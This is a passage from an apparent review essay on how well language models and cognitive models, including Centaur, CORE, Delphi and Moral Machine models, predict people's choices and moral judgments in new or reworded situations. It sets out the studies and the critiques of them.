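| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal problems | 0.0121 |
| GPT-4o, fine-tuned on verbal problems and BEAST's forecasts | 0.0123 |
| Neural network using numerical summaries of the text | 0.0138 |
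| Language model prompted to act as participants | 0.0170 |
| The same, with personalities based on BEAST | 0.0220 |
| Regression on BEAST-like features extracted from the text | 0.0395 |

Every attempt to add BEAST made the forecasts worse or left them about the same. On numerical problems from choices13k, by contrast, BEAST-GB predicted better than a fine-tuned GPT-4o, with an error of about 0.009 versus 0.0104. The descriptions omit the payoffs and probabilities that BEAST needs, so Marantz and Plonsky had a language model judge, for instance, which option sounded better in the worst case. If those judgments differed from the participants' own impressions, features based on them would have failed even if people were still weighing worst cases. The result is therefore stronger evidence against this way of applying BEAST to text than against BEAST's account of choice.

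Real numerical choices seemed to help predict choices in the verbal problems, reducing the error from 0.0121 to 0.0110. This suggests the two kinds of choice have something in common, although a difference this small on 100 problems could be due to chance.

Prompting a language model to act as a participant looks the most like simulation, but it did worse than fine-tuning a model on people's choices. It also used much less human data, because people's choices were used only to adjust the model's answers afterward. The comparison therefore doesn't show whether a real simulator would do better.

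All the verbal test problems came from the same source as the training problems, with descriptions written by a language model that was sometimes told to stress a lottery's advantages or disadvantages. A fine-tuned model could learn how people respond to that kind of slant. It would have to transfer to texts that people wrote for other purposes to predict responses to an advertisement or a warning sign, Marantz and Plonsky's everyday examples of verbal descriptions.

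## Models trained on many experiments at once, and how they do on experiments they have not seen

A model fitted only to choices between lotteries can't forecast how people learn a card game or solve a logic puzzle. Centaur, a language model fine-tuned on choices from 160 experiments, is meant to cover all of these tasks. The hope is that if a model is trained on enough different experiments, almost any new one will resemble some of them. Binz and colleagues say Centaur can predict behavior in any experiment that can be described in ordinary language.

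### How Binz and colleagues built Centaur

The training data, called Psych-101, contain 10,681,650 choices by 60,092 people. Binz and colleagues wrote out each person's whole session as text: the instructions, what appeared on the screen, which key the person pressed and what happened next. In a game with two slot machines, for example, a line might record that the participant pressed C and got −8 points. Special marks surround each of the participant's responses.

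They then took Llama 3.1 70B, a language model from Meta with about 70 billion connection strengths, and trained it to predict the marked responses. Errors on the rest of the text didn't count. Llama's own connection strengths stayed fixed, and training adjusted only a small correction to each one of its layers. Where a layer of Llama multiplies its input *X* by a matrix *W*, the corrected layer computes

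$$Y = XW + \alpha X L_1 L_2$$

*L*₁ has only eight columns and *L*₂ only eight rows, and α scales the correction. If *W* has 8,000 rows and 8,000 columns, it contains 64 million fixed numbers, while the correction contains 128,000 adjustable ones. Across the whole model, the adjustable numbers amounted to 0.15 percent of Llama's size. So most of what Centaur contains about words, games and people comes from Llama's original training on text, before any training on the transcripts.

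Binz and colleagues first tested Centaur on participants in the training experiments whose data they had left out of training. Its average negative log-likelihood was 0.44, compared with 0.58 for the original Llama and 0.56 for a collection of theory-based models, each designed for a particular kind of experiment. Centaur predicted better than the theory-based models in every experiment but one.

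This comparison favors Centaur because it received everything the person had done so far in the session, while each theory-based model used the same parameters for everyone. Centaur could adjust its forecasts for someone who was unusually cautious or tended to repeat the last choice. To see how much this mattered, Binz and colleagues had Centaur predict each choice without the person's earlier choices in two experiments, choices13k and a study of choices between sooner and later rewards. Centaur then only matched the theory-based models and reached roughly half of the estimated noise ceiling. This result is more relevant to forecasting reactions to a new dilemma, because the forecaster usually has no record of how the same people answered dozens of similar ones.

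### Three tests on unfamiliar experiments

The magic-carpet game, the three-option game and the logic questions mentioned earlier were Binz and colleagues' main tests of whether Centaur could predict behavior in new experiments. In the original version of the magic-carpet game, a player picks one of two spaceships, each of which usually flies to a particular planet, and then asks one of the aliens there for treasure. The magic-carpet version has the same two steps but a different story. For the two games, Binz and colleagues fitted a theory-based model to the most similar training experiment and applied it to the new one without refitting, as the generalization criterion requires. They couldn't do this for the logic questions because no training experiment was similar enough.

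The table shows the negative log-likelihoods, with the score of an even guess added.

| Test | Centaur | Llama | Theory-based model | Even guess |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| New story, same structure | 0.51 | 0.63 | 0.61 | 0.69 |
| Three options instead of two | 0.42 | 0.62 | 0.98 | 1.10 |
| Logical reasoning | 1.65 | 1.92 | – | 1.61, if every answer is one of five options |

The first result is solid but modest, because only the story was new. In the second test, the 0.20 gap between Centaur and Llama is a better measure of what Centaur gained from the other experiments than the much larger gap between Centaur and the theory-based model (0.42 versus 0.98). The theory-based model was hardly better than guessing, and Llama beat it easily without any training on psychological experiments.

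The third test matters most here because its kind of task was new to Centaur. Binz and colleagues describe the result as evidence that Centaur captures behavior even in an entirely new domain. But Law School Admission Test questions offer five answers each. If all the responses were answers to such questions, guessing evenly would score ln 5, or 1.61, slightly better than Centaur's 1.65. Fine-tuning would still have improved on Llama's 1.92, but a model could make that improvement just by becoming less confident and spreading its forecasts over the available options, without capturing anything about how people reason.

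Binz and colleagues plot a line for random guessing but don't give its value in the text, and 1.61 may not be exactly right. Oh and Gobet point out that a grammar test from the same study mixed five-option questions with questions that asked people to rate their own performance as a number. Suppose the logic test did this too, and one response in 20 was a whole number from 0 to 100. An even guess would then score

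$$0.95 \times \ln 5 + 0.05 \times \ln 101 = 1.76$$

Centaur would beat that, but perhaps only because it predicted the self-ratings well. Without separate scores for the two kinds of response, the test doesn't establish that Centaur can predict people's answers to logic questions.

Binz and colleagues also tested Centaur on six other new experiments, including moral dilemmas and economic games. Its predictions were better than Llama's in five of them. In the sixth, a task that required long sequences of decisions, the difference could easily have been due to chance.

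### Whether Centaur uses the task or just the pattern of choices

Several critics suspected that Centaur predicted well for the wrong reasons. In *Centaur May Have Learned a Shortcut that Explains Away Psychological Tasks*, Xie and Zhu (2025) removed everything about the task and left only the sequence of choices. Centaur still predicted better than the theory-based models in some experiments. When they removed the earlier choices instead, Centaur did worse than the theory-based models in other experiments. They concluded that much of Centaur's advantage came from patterns in the sequence, such as a habit of repeating or alternating responses.

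A forecaster who relied on such habits would do badly in a new situation. In the deli, someone might correctly predict that a customer who has objected to nine people in a row will object to the tenth, without considering what the tenth person wants. This method gives no forecast for the first case, and it fails whenever the details of the case change people's minds.

Liu and Ding (2025), in *Can Centaur truly simulate human cognition?*, tested Centaur on the four tasks where it had the largest advantage. They deleted the instructions in one condition, replaced them with an order to always answer J in another, and kept only the choices in a third. Centaur beat the theory-based models on all four tasks in the first two conditions, and on two of the four in the third. Liu and Ding took this as evidence that Centaur doesn't truly understand instructions, although its forecasts were significantly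 better with the original text.

The order to answer J is a strange test of a predictor, because the transcript after the order showed a person pressing other keys. A model trained to predict that person's next response should ignore the order. Deleting the instructions still leaves most of the task in the transcript. In one of the four tasks, people decided whether to plant trees in two gardens, and each line of the transcript described a tree and reported the points it would have earned, so a reader could work out the aim from a few lines.

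The theory-based models were also easy to beat. Oh and Gobet list a negative log-likelihood of 0.91 for the one on the gardening task. Guessing evenly between two options scores 0.69, so a model that ignored the transcript and guessed would have beaten it. On another of the four tasks, the theory-based model scored 1.04, only slightly better than the 1.10 for guessing. Beating these models is therefore weak evidence, whether of insight when a model has full information or of a shortcut when it has little.

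Oh and Gobet ran a much larger test in August 2026. They trained fourteen smaller models on Psych-101 in the same way as Centaur, using language models with between 135 million and 14 billion connection strengths. Then they divided the text into four kinds of information: the instructions, the stimuli (what the person was looking at on each trial), the feedback and the person's earlier choices. They removed these in steps and measured how much of each model's advantage over guessing remained:

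$$R = \frac{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{reduced}}}{\ln k - \text{NLL}_{\text{full}}}$$

For example, if a model scores 0.45 on a two-option task with the full text and 0.49 without the instructions, it retains (0.693 − 0.49) / (0.693 − 0.45), or 84 percent, of its advantage. The table gives the averages for eight of the models across 27 experiments.

| What the model received | Advantage retained |
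|---|---|
| Full text | 1.00 |
| No instructions | 0.84 |
| Instructions cut to the available responses, details of stimuli and feedback masked | −0.12 |
| Mainly the earlier choices | −0.26 |

In the third condition, Oh and Gobet kept the layout of each trial but replaced the details with phrases such as "some points" or "a shape". This step accounts for 75.7 percent of the total fall from 1.00 to −0.26, and it left the models slightly worse than guessing. So Liu and Ding were right that the instructions matter little, but these models depended on what people saw and what happened after they chose. Choice history alone was enough in the two sequential tasks that Xie and Zhu examined, but not in most experiments.

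The drop in scores probably exaggerates how much the models depend on the details. None of them had trained on masked transcripts, so masking also made the text unfamiliar, and scores below zero mean that the models made confident but wrong forecasts. A model trained from the start on choices alone might have done better than guessing. The test also used smaller models, not Centaur. Still, the test makes the strongest version of the shortcut explanation hard to defend.

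Oh and Gobet also shuffled the order of earlier trials in two experiments. The forecasts barely changed in one, where people picked the odd one out of unrelated sets of objects and the order was irrelevant. They changed in the other, where each offer depended on the person's previous answer.

### Whether Centaur runs a human-like process

A model can use the right information without processing it as people do. In *Not Even Wrong*, Orr, Cranford and colleagues (2025) argue that Centaur is a unified model of behavior without cognition. They note that no serious theory of memory allows memories to become easier to recall over time, or people to remember long lists better than short ones. Centaur could learn either pattern if it were in the training data. The paper cites Bowers and colleagues for tests of such cases. This is the problem described earlier, that many functions fit the same data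 but make different predictions elsewhere. A theory that rules out impossible behavior gives a forecaster some protection where data are missing, but Centaur has no such constraint built in.

Orr and colleagues also think Centaur's abilities are less varied than the 160 experiments suggest, because its task is always to estimate the next piece of text. *Zenons Demon and the Denial of Domain-Generality for Transformer-Based Computational Models* (2026) similarly says that Centaur receives each experiment as a sequence of text to continue. That may not matter to someone who only wants forecasts, but Orr and colleagues also point out that participants in many of the original experiments looked at pictures and had limited time to respond, and did not see the text versions that Centaur received. A forecast about a new situation therefore depends partly on which details someone chooses to write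 down.

Binz and colleagues offered some evidence about Centaur's internal workings. Its uncertainty predicted people's response times better than Llama's did, and its internal activity better predicted brain scans of people playing the two-step game. But in *Taming the Centaur(s) with LAPITHS*, Da Pelo, Donvito and colleagues (2026) got comparable results from other language models with no special training on the game. The models retrieved a description of how the game works, and some fitted people's choices about as well as Centaur did. Models without task-specific training could also match human brain activity closely. If quite different systems pass the same tests, passing them isn't good evidence that Centaur uses the same process as people.

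Another test is whether a model can produce a whole session of human-like behavior when it receives only its own earlier responses. Forecasting an experiment nobody has run requires this, because there are no human choices to give the model along the way, and small errors can build up. Binz and colleagues found that Centaur earned an average reward of 54.1 in a two-option game on which people averaged 52.8, and that it explored uncertain options about as much as people did. However, Centaur had trained on this game. In *Not Yet AlphaFold for the Mind*, named after the program that predicts protein structures, Namazova and colleagues (2025) examined the same game and two others. In one of them, the first option pays off 80 percent of the time and the second 20 percent, until the two swap halfway through, so a model that simulates people well must switch options about as quickly as they do.

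### Familiar experiments hide differences that new ones reveal

Oh and Gobet also compared how their models did on familiar and unfamiliar experiments. To keep the comparison fair, they focused on eight models from two families that could all handle transcripts of the same length. On new participants in the Psych-101 experiments, the eight scored between 0.509 and 0.537, a spread of 0.028. Centaur scored within this range, at 0.524, when they reran it, although it is at least five times larger than any of the eight.

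They then tested the models on 18 experiments from Psych-201, a larger successor to Psych-101, that none of the models had trained on. The scores now ran from 0.788 to 1.033, a spread of 0.244. Larger models did better, with no sign of leveling off, and the smallest did much worse. A researcher who had looked only at the familiar experiments would have thought the models were interchangeable and might have chosen the smallest.

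Qwen3-14B, the best model in the study that had not been fine-tuned on the psychology data, scored 0.647 on the familiar experiments, and all fourteen fine-tuned models beat it. On the 18 new experiments it scored 0.869, and only three of the fourteen beat it. Most of the fourteen started from smaller and weaker language models, so this doesn't mean that fine-tuning made forecasts worse. But on new experiments, a large model relying on what it had learned from ordinary text often predicted better than a small one fine-tuned on ten million choices.

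These scores don't indicate how good the forecasts were in absolute terms, because nobody has published theory-based models for Psych-201. The study also doesn't show how many experiments a model needs, because Oh and Gobet varied the number of participants but included all 160 experiments every time. Each doubling of the data helped less than the one before. Training on twice as many kinds of experiment might help much more than training on twice as many people, as it did when Andrews and colleagues gave their models data from three subject pools instead of one.

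### Training a model as an assistant makes it a worse predictor

In May 2026, Binz, Akata and colleagues introduced the full Psych-201 dataset in *Post-training makes large language models less human-like*. It contains about 25.9 million responses from 208,021 people and covers more countries, age groups and kinds of experiment than Psych-101. They used it to compare base models, which have only learned to continue text, with post-trained versions, which developers had trained further to follow instructions, reason step by step or handle images.

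Post-training made models worse at forecasting human responses in almost every comparison. The average effect size (*d*, the difference between two averages divided by the standard deviation) was 0.11 for models trained to follow instructions and 0.14 for models trained to reason. By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small. In the Qwen family, the effect of instruction training grew from 0.02 in the second generation to 0.16 in version 3.5, even though the base models kept improving.

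Post-trained models also correctly predicted people's responses less often than base models did, which overconfidence alone, meaning too little probability on the less common answers, wouldn't cause. The effect was largest for language and reasoning tasks. Binz and colleagues suggest that reasoning training rewards correct answers and so overwrites the human errors a base model learned from text.

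This calls for caution when prompting a chat assistant to play a participant, as Marantz and Plonsky did with lotteries described in words, because the assistant may report what a careful reasoner would choose. Describing the participant didn't help either. When Binz and colleagues supplied details such as age, nationality and education, the effect on forecasts of individual responses ranged from *d* = −0.02 to 0.02.

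Post-training on human choices had the opposite effect, improving Centaur's forecasts on tasks outside its training data by an average of *d* = 0.28 (standard error 0.10). Because this result averages over many experiments, it is better evidence of generalization than any of the three original tests. It isn't wholly independent of them, though, since the studies that Psych-201 adds to Psych-101 include the magic-carpet game, the three-option game and the logic questions. The average also can't show which new experiments Centaur predicts well. Centaur could do much better in games resembling its training data and no better elsewhere.

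Centaur's improvement is compatible with the smaller models' disappointing results because the baselines differ. Centaur's gain is relative to a language model without its fine-tuning, whereas Oh and Gobet compared all fourteen of their models with one strong untuned model. Together, the studies suggest that training on many experiments helps with new ones, but works best when the model is large and already has a lot of general knowledge.

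### A much smaller model built from principles of memory

Two of Centaur's creators took nearly the opposite approach in *A small cognitive core explains human behavior at scale* (Binz and Schulz, October 2026). They built their model, CORE (Contextual Retrieval and Encoding), from established ideas about memory and trained it only on transcripts of experiments. It has 452,608 adjustable numbers, less than a hundred-thousandth of Centaur's total.

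CORE converts a transcript into speech sounds and processes them one at a time. At each step *t*, a memory layer receives an input *x*ₜ and computes a key *k*ₜ, which works like a label for storing information. It first compares the input with what the memory already holds under that key:

$$v_t = x_t - H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t)\,k_t$$

*H* is the memory, a table of associations, and α is the fraction of each association that survives from the previous step. The difference *v*ₜ is a prediction error. The layer adds the error to the memory, scaled by a learning rate β:

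$$H_t = H_{t-1}\,\mathrm{diag}(\alpha_t) + \mathrm{diag}(\beta_t)\,v_t k_t^{\top}$$

To retrieve something, the layer computes a query *q*ₜ and outputs *H*ₜ*q*ₜ. The closer a stored key is to the query, the more its contents contribute to the output.

In a simplified version with single numbers, suppose the key and the query are both 1, the memory holds 10, 90 percent of it survives, and the learning rate is 0.5. The memory then predicts 9. If the input is 5, the error is −4, and half of that is added to the memory, which becomes 9 − 2 = 7. This is close to the delta rule in the card-game models, with forgetting added. But CORE has six layers of such memories, and it computes the keys, forgetting and learning rates from the current input.

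These equations express psychological assumptions, so CORE is closer to a theory-based model than Centaur is. But no theory specifies how it should compute a key or a learning rate; it learned to do so from data. Binz and Schulz describe it as intermediate between classical cognitive models and black boxes. They found some human-like patterns inside it. For example, learning rates tended to fall as a game went on, as they should for someone who becomes more certain, and memories faded faster at the boundary between games.

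Binz and Schulz fitted CORE to about 7 million choices from 137 button-pressing experiments in Psych-201. They held out up to 100 sessions from each of the 62 studies the experiments came from. Dividing each model's total score by the 597,873 choices in those sessions gives an average negative log-likelihood of 0.44 for CORE, 0.55 for a small Transformer (the standard design for language models) with the same number of layers, and 0.65 for Centaur. CORE predicted better than Centaur in 47 of the 62 studies.

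The people in this test were new to CORE, but every study had contributed to its training. Centaur had trained on the earlier dataset, so some of the studies were new to it, including the three-option game used in one of its original tests. The comparison therefore can't show that CORE would predict an unfamiliar experiment better than Centaur. The comparison with the Transformer is fairer, because Binz and Schulz trained it and CORE on the same studies. But it also concerns familiar experiments, where Oh and Gobet found that very different models can look alike.

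CORE's assumption that text should be divided into speech sounds did help it predict new sessions. Binz and Schulz also tried a version that divided text into common word fragments, as most language models do. It fitted the training data better than CORE but predicted the held-out sessions worse. Its table of fragments contained about 1.75 million adjustable numbers, compared with 11,136 for the sounds, which gave it more room to learn accidental details.

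Binz and Schulz also had CORE generate complete sessions, which reproduced 50 of the 67 main effects reported in the original studies.

| Kind of experiment | Effects reproduced |
|---|---|
| Exploration | 11 of 11 |
| Learning from rewards | 10 of 11 |
| Risky choices and choices over time | 9 of 13 |
| Planning | 4 of 6 |
| Learning functions and categories | 9 of 14 |
| Language and social judgment | 7 of 12 |

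Generating a whole session is harder than predicting the next choice, but CORE had again been trained on data from these studies. It may have missed a few of the effects because the effects themselves are weak. Six of the 17 missing effects went in the right direction but weren't statistically significant, and some of these six didn't always appear when Binz and Schulz drew new samples from the human data.

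The failures in language and social judgment are more serious for predicting judgments about new dilemmas. CORE didn't reliably tell grammatical sentences from ungrammatical ones, and it missed the effect of wording on judgments about sacrificing one person to save others. Binz and Schulz think it failed because these tasks require knowledge people acquire outside the laboratory. In the deli example, CORE might infer from earlier answers that a customer is tolerant, but unless wallets appeared in its transcripts, it would have no information about why someone might hurry to return one. Centaur at least starts from a language model trained on an enormous amount of text about such things.

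Researchers could test whether principles of memory help a model extrapolate by fitting CORE and a Transformer to the same subset of the 62 studies and scoring both on the rest. Both models would have equally little general knowledge, so if CORE predicted the held-out studies better, that would be evidence that its assumptions about memory hold beyond the experiments it was fitted to.

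## Predicting moral judgments on new and reworded dilemmas

Changing one detail of a story can reverse people's moral judgment of it. Most people would condemn killing a bear to please a child but accept killing it to save the child. A predictor of moral judgments therefore has to pick out the details that matter, even in sentences that were not in its training data. In some tests, language models seem to do this very well.

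Dillion, Tandon and colleagues, in *Can AI language models replace human participants?* (2023), collected 464 short scenarios from five published papers, such as yelling at a server, stealing a parking space and saving someone from an oncoming car. They gave GPT-3.5, an OpenAI language model, 16 other scenarios as examples, then had it rate how moral each of the 464 actions was. Its ratings correlated at 0.95 with the average human ratings, where 1 would be a perfect straight-line relationship. They also ran checks to make sure that GPT-3.5 hadn't simply memorized the scenarios.

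*Investigating machine moral judgement through the Delphi experiment* (Jiang, Hwang and colleagues, 2025) describes Delphi, a smaller language model trained specifically on moral judgments. Its training data, the Norm Bank, contain 1.7 million judgments of everyday situations, mostly by educated white Americans. Delphi matched held-out judgments from the same collection 92.8 percent of the time, compared with 79.5 percent for GPT-4 given no examples. But training on a thousandth of the data, about 1,700 judgments, was enough to reach 86.9 percent, which suggests that most of the held-out situations were fairly easy.

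The team also wrote 259 new situations by adding context to simple actions. When the context made people judge an action more or less favorably, Delphi's judgment always moved in the same direction, and moved by the right amount 74.5 percent of the time. This is good evidence that an outside predictor can predict people's judgments of new combinations of familiar details.

Delphi was less reliable on questions further from its training data. It called eating with the left hand normal in India, where people consider it unclean. This is a concept shift, since people in India judge the same act differently from the Americans Delphi learned from. Delphi also sometimes made mistakes that people rarely make on strange questions, such as whether genocide is acceptable if it creates jobs.

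### What a high correlation can hide

GPT-3.5 beat Delphi on Dillion and colleagues' scenarios, but Delphi beat GPT-3.5 on the Norm Bank, so the better predictor depends on the test. It also depends on how predictions are scored, because a model's correlation with people doesn't change if it exaggerates every judgment by the same factor. Ohio State University's *Study Shows ChatGPT Cannot Reliably Mirror Human Moral Judgment* (2026) describes a comparison of two GPT models with 940 people on 60 situations. The models' ratings correlated highly with people's but differed clearly from the human averages in 52 situations.

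High correlations are also easy to get if the scenarios are extreme. Schröder, Morgenroth and colleagues (2025), in *Large Language Models Do Not Simulate Human Psychology*, retested 30 of the 464 scenarios on a scale from −4 (extremely unethical) to 4 (extremely ethical). The average human ratings ranged from 2.4 to 3.4 for the 16 good deeds and from −3.5 to −1.9 for the 14 bad ones. Rating every good deed 3 and every bad deed −3 would give a correlation of 0.99 with these averages. The four language models' correlations were between 0.97 and 0.99, which they could have achieved just by telling good deeds from bad ones.

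Average ratings also don't show how much people disagree. Park, Schoenegger and Zhu (2024), in *Diminished diversity-of-thought in a standard large language model*, tried to repeat 14 psychology studies with GPT-3.5. They couldn't analyze six of them because GPT-3.5 gave nearly the same answer every time to questions that divide people. In the deli example, such a model might predict that most people will accept the man with the wallet but miss the fifth who object. This may be fixable, since *The threat of analytic flexibility in using large language models* (2025) cites a study in which fine-tuned models accurately reproduced whole distributions of answers.

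Dillion and colleagues noticed that GPT-3.5 did worse when moral considerations conflicted. People condemned coaches who rooted for the opposing team, but GPT-3.5 didn't. It also judged killing enemies in war more harshly than people did.

### Thirty scenarios with a few words changed

Schröder and colleagues reworded each of their 30 scenarios to change its meaning while keeping most of the words. They randomly assigned people to rate either the original or the reworded versions, and analyzed the ratings of the 374 who passed an attention check. They gave four language models the same instructions, plus some examples of rated scenarios, and repeated each request ten times.

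In one scenario, someone campaigns to release wrongfully convicted prisoners. People gave this an average rating of 2.60, which fell to −1.35 when "wrongfully" became "rightfully". The rating from GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model, barely changed, from 3.86 to 3.81. In another scenario, someone takes a shortcut during a marathon to win. When the person instead ran the course to win, the human rating rose from −2.51 to 1.22, but GPT-4o-mini's fell slightly, from −3.80 to −3.90.

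| | Correlation with people, original | Correlation with people, reworded | Average change in rating |
|---|---|---|---|
| People | – | – | 2.20 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.97 | 0.46 | 0.75 |
| GPT-4o-mini | 0.99 | 0.53 | 0.42 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 0.99 | 0.64 | 1.18 |
| Centaur | 0.99 | 0.61 | 1.25 |

People's ratings of the original scenarios correlated at 0.54 with other people's ratings of the reworded ones. A predictor that ignored the rewording and repeated the original human ratings would therefore have done about as well as GPT-4o-mini and better than GPT-3.5. Llama and Centaur did only slightly better than that. Centaur's extra training on human choices gave it no noticeable advantage over Llama here.

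In the published averages, GPT-4o-mini missed the human average by about 0.9 points on the original scenarios and 2.8 on the reworded ones. Someone who rated every reworded scenario as neutral would have missed by only 1.1. Rewording switched the average human rating between ethical and unethical in eight of the 30 pairs, but never switched GPT-4o-mini's.

Schröder and colleagues attribute these failures to how language models generalize. They argue that a model trained on text should respond similarly to inputs with similar wording, but will not necessarily do so when only the meanings are similar.

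### Other explanations for the failures

Some of the reworded scenarios are odd. One has an elderly mosquito trying to get into an elevator, and another has someone rescuing a tree from an injured kitten. A model might reasonably treat such sentences as mistakes, although the instructions said they weren't. People may have misread some of them too, since they gave a rating of 1.76 to helping a man in a wheelchair *into* a busy intersection. But GPT-4o-mini's two largest errors were on the prisoner and marathon scenarios, which are clear.

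The rewording also removed most of the extremes. The standard deviation of the average human ratings fell from 2.9 to 1.3, and when ratings are closer together, errors of the same size reduce the correlation more. Suppose a model's errors are unrelated to the human ratings and just large enough to give a correlation of 0.97 on the original scenarios. Errors of the same size would give about

$$\frac{1.3}{\sqrt{1.3^2 + 0.73^2}} = 0.87$$

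on the reworded ones. The smaller spread therefore explains some of the fall, but far from all of it.

The wording of the request may also matter. Schröder and colleagues asked the models to rate the actions, not to forecast how people would rate them. *Machine Behavior in Relational Moral Dilemmas* (2026) asked six models about someone who witnesses a crime by a stranger, colleague, friend or relative. The models nearly always answered yes when asked whether reporting the crime is right, but much less often when asked whether people do report it, especially for friends and relatives. Their forecasts of people's moral verdicts might also differ from their own verdicts, so Schröder and colleagues might have gotten better results by asking for forecasts directly.

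In *Diagnosing Moral Reasoning Acquisition in Language Models*, Liu, Jiang and colleagues (2025) found some support for the idea that models rely on similar examples. They trained BERT, an older and much smaller language model, to identify which moral value a situation involves. For example, kicking a child out of his own birthday party and hiding marijuana use from one's mother both count as subverting authority. More training data didn't improve BERT's accuracy on held-out situations from the Norm Bank's largest source. They suggest that a model can classify a new situation correctly only if it has learned from a very similar one. But Delphi did improve with more data on a different task, predicting approval.

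The four models in the rewording test are also old, and no one appears to have published a rerun with models from 2026. Even if newer chat models failed, that wouldn't show that every outside predictor must fail, because a network trained on thousands of pairs like the two about prisoners might learn which changes of wording matter. Schröder and colleagues didn't test Delphi, whose training data included many actions in varying contexts.

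A September 2026 study suggests that models can match people's average moral ratings while attributing different motives. Wu and Dreher (2026), in *Human-like moral judgments conceal divergent motive attributions in large language models*, asked five models and two groups of people about a doctor who either stayed silent about fraudulent billing or reported it. The models ranked the doctor's moral character across the versions as people did, but they described whistleblowers as more helpful, less selfish and less hostile than people did. *Large language models underrepresent malice and overreport virtue* (2026) reports that each simulated participant had its own age, gender and student status, but that matching the prompts to the two human groups changed the ratings little. A model that assumed good motives could also get the moral judgment wrong in a new case that depended on whether the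 doctor wanted to hurt a rival.

### Details that shouldn't matter

A model can also react too strongly to irrelevant details. In *Are Language Models Sensitive to Morally Irrelevant Distractors?*, Shaw, Hahn and colleagues (2026) put short, unrelated emotional stories or pictures before moral questions, such as a description of a pleasant picnic or a foul smell. Unpleasant stories made Llama-3.2-3B, a small model, more than 30 percent less likely on average to choose the action that followed a moral rule, even when the right answer was clear.

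GPT-4.1, the only large model in the study, was much steadier, and most of the effects on its judgments of other people's behavior weren't statistically significant. Shaw and colleagues didn't collect human ratings for the same combinations of stories and questions, so the results don't show how much worse the forecasts became. Some experiments suggest that smells and noise influence people's moral behavior too, and a perfect predictor would have to change its forecasts wherever people changed their judgments, whether or not they had a good reason.

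### Predicting choices in the Moral Machine

The Moral Machine, an online experiment, collected about 40 million decisions about whom a driverless car should save. *Scaling up Psychology via Scientific Regret Minimization* (Agrawal, Peterson and Griffiths, 2019) used 15.2 million of them, in which an empty car has to hit one of two groups. The groups contain up to 20 kinds of character, such as a girl, a doctor, a criminal or a dog, who may be crossing the road legally or illegally.

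Their theory-based model gives each group a value:

$$v = \sum_i u_i l_i + \sum_m \lambda_m f_m$$

Here *l*ᵢ is the number of characters of kind *i* in the group, and *u*ᵢ is the value of saving one of them. Each *f*ₘ is 1 if a moral principle applies and 0 otherwise, and λₘ is the weight of that principle. At first there were two principles, which lowered a group's value if its members were crossing illegally or if saving them required the car to swerve. The penalty for swerving reflects omission bias, people's tendency to judge harm they cause by acting as worse than harm they allow. The probability of saving the left group is then

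$$P(\text{left}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-(v_{\text{left}} - v_{\text{right}})}}$$

If the left group's value is higher by 1, for example, the model predicts that 73 percent of people will save that group. The model predicted held-out decisions better than a neural network with little data, but the network overtook it with enough data, just as networks overtook the theories of risky choice.

Agrawal and colleagues then looked for what the theory was missing by comparing it with the network's predictions instead of the raw data, which can be misleading. In one dilemma, 99.4 percent of 649 participants appeared to choose to kill four people to save a dog and three cats. Only 11 to 26 percent made the equivalent choice in 44 very similar dilemmas, so the odd result was probably noise. The network had predicted 17 percent for that dilemma. Differences between the network's predictions and the theory's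 led the researchers to add principles such as saving humans before animals and the young before the old, and later some combinations of principles.

| Model | Held-out decisions predicted correctly |
|---|---|
| Values of the characters only | 71.9% |
| With the two original principles | 75.6% |
| With all the added principles | 76.8% |
| Neural network | 76.8% |

The best possible accuracy was at most about 80.4 percent, the score of a table that stored the most common choice in every dilemma. That figure is slightly too high because the researchers scored the table on the same decisions they used to build it.

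The researchers also tested three of the discovered patterns on new participants. One involved choosing between a child and an old person. According to the original equation, adding the same adult to both groups should make no difference, because it adds the same amount to both values. But in the Moral Machine data, when the child's group was crossing illegally, people were less willing to save that group if it included an adult. People may have excused a child alone for not knowing better. In the new experiment, the researchers found this difference in three of the four comparisons where they expected it.

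The results are impressive for a theory-based model, but every dilemma used the same set of character types. If one group included a paramedic on the way to an emergency, neither the equation nor the network would have an input for her, so someone would first have to decide whether to count her as a doctor.

A language model can take a written description of a new character, such as a paramedic, as input. *The moral machine experiment on large language models* (Takemoto, 2024) found that GPT-4 and three other models generally matched people's preferences for saving humans over pets and more lives over fewer, but tended to apply them more rigidly. *Robustness of large language models in moral judgements* (Oh and Demberg, 2025) found that models' answers to such dilemmas could change when the options were labeled "(A)" and "(B)" instead of "Case 1" and "Case 2". It concluded that earlier comparisons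 between models and people were unreliable.

Evidence is mixed on whether larger, more capable models do better. *Scaling Laws for Moral Machine Judgment in Large Language Models* (2026) reports that agreement with human preferences in the Moral Machine improves steadily with a model's size. However, in *Differences in the Moral Foundations of Large Language Models*, Kirgis (2025) found that more capable models differed more from a representative sample of people on a questionnaire about values such as loyalty and fairness. The tests measure different things, so both results could be right. Binz and colleagues also found that training models as assistants makes them worse at predicting people, and the most capable models tend to have had more of this training.

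### Adding moral principles to a language model

A hybrid system could combine a language model's ability to interpret new situations with the structure of a moral theory. Jiang and colleagues built one from Delphi. It splits a description into parts, rewords it in several ways and collects Delphi's rating of each version. It then adds judgments from ten general principles, such as not killing, and looks for the most consistent overall answer. For a genocide that serves a greater good, Delphi rates the greater good positively, but its negative rating of genocide and the rule against killing outweigh this. The hybrid was 3.7 percent more accurate than Delphi on difficult, morally charged questions from users, but 2.0 percent less accurate on the more ordinary cases in the Norm Bank.

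*Morality is Contextual* (Morlat, Nahon and colleagues, 2025) presents a hybrid system called COMETH, which learns from human judgments which circumstances matter for a given action. The study collected judgments of blame, support or neutrality from 101 people on 300 scenarios involving six actions, such as stealing, euthanasia and killing to protect someone. COMETH groups scenarios that people judged alike and uses a language model to list features the scenarios share, such as an armed attacker. It then learns how strongly each feature indicates each group, so it can assign a new scenario to a group and predict how people usually judge it.

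COMETH matched the most common human judgment about 60 percent of the time, while the same language models without it averaged about 30 percent. With three possible answers, random guessing would average 33 percent. The comparison favors COMETH because it had learned from the survey and the other models had not. Only about 17 people judged each scenario, so the most common judgment was uncertain for divisive cases. COMETH also learns separately about each action, so it would have no groups to choose from for an action outside the original six.

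## Predicting when people accept an exception to a rule

A customer walks to the front of a deli line to ask the cashier when the shop closes. The rule is first come, first served, but most people would probably let him ask. They might object if he had twenty questions or ordered a sandwich. Nobody can list all such cases in advance, so a predictor can't just look up the answer in a stored rule, and the answer from the most similar past case can be wrong.

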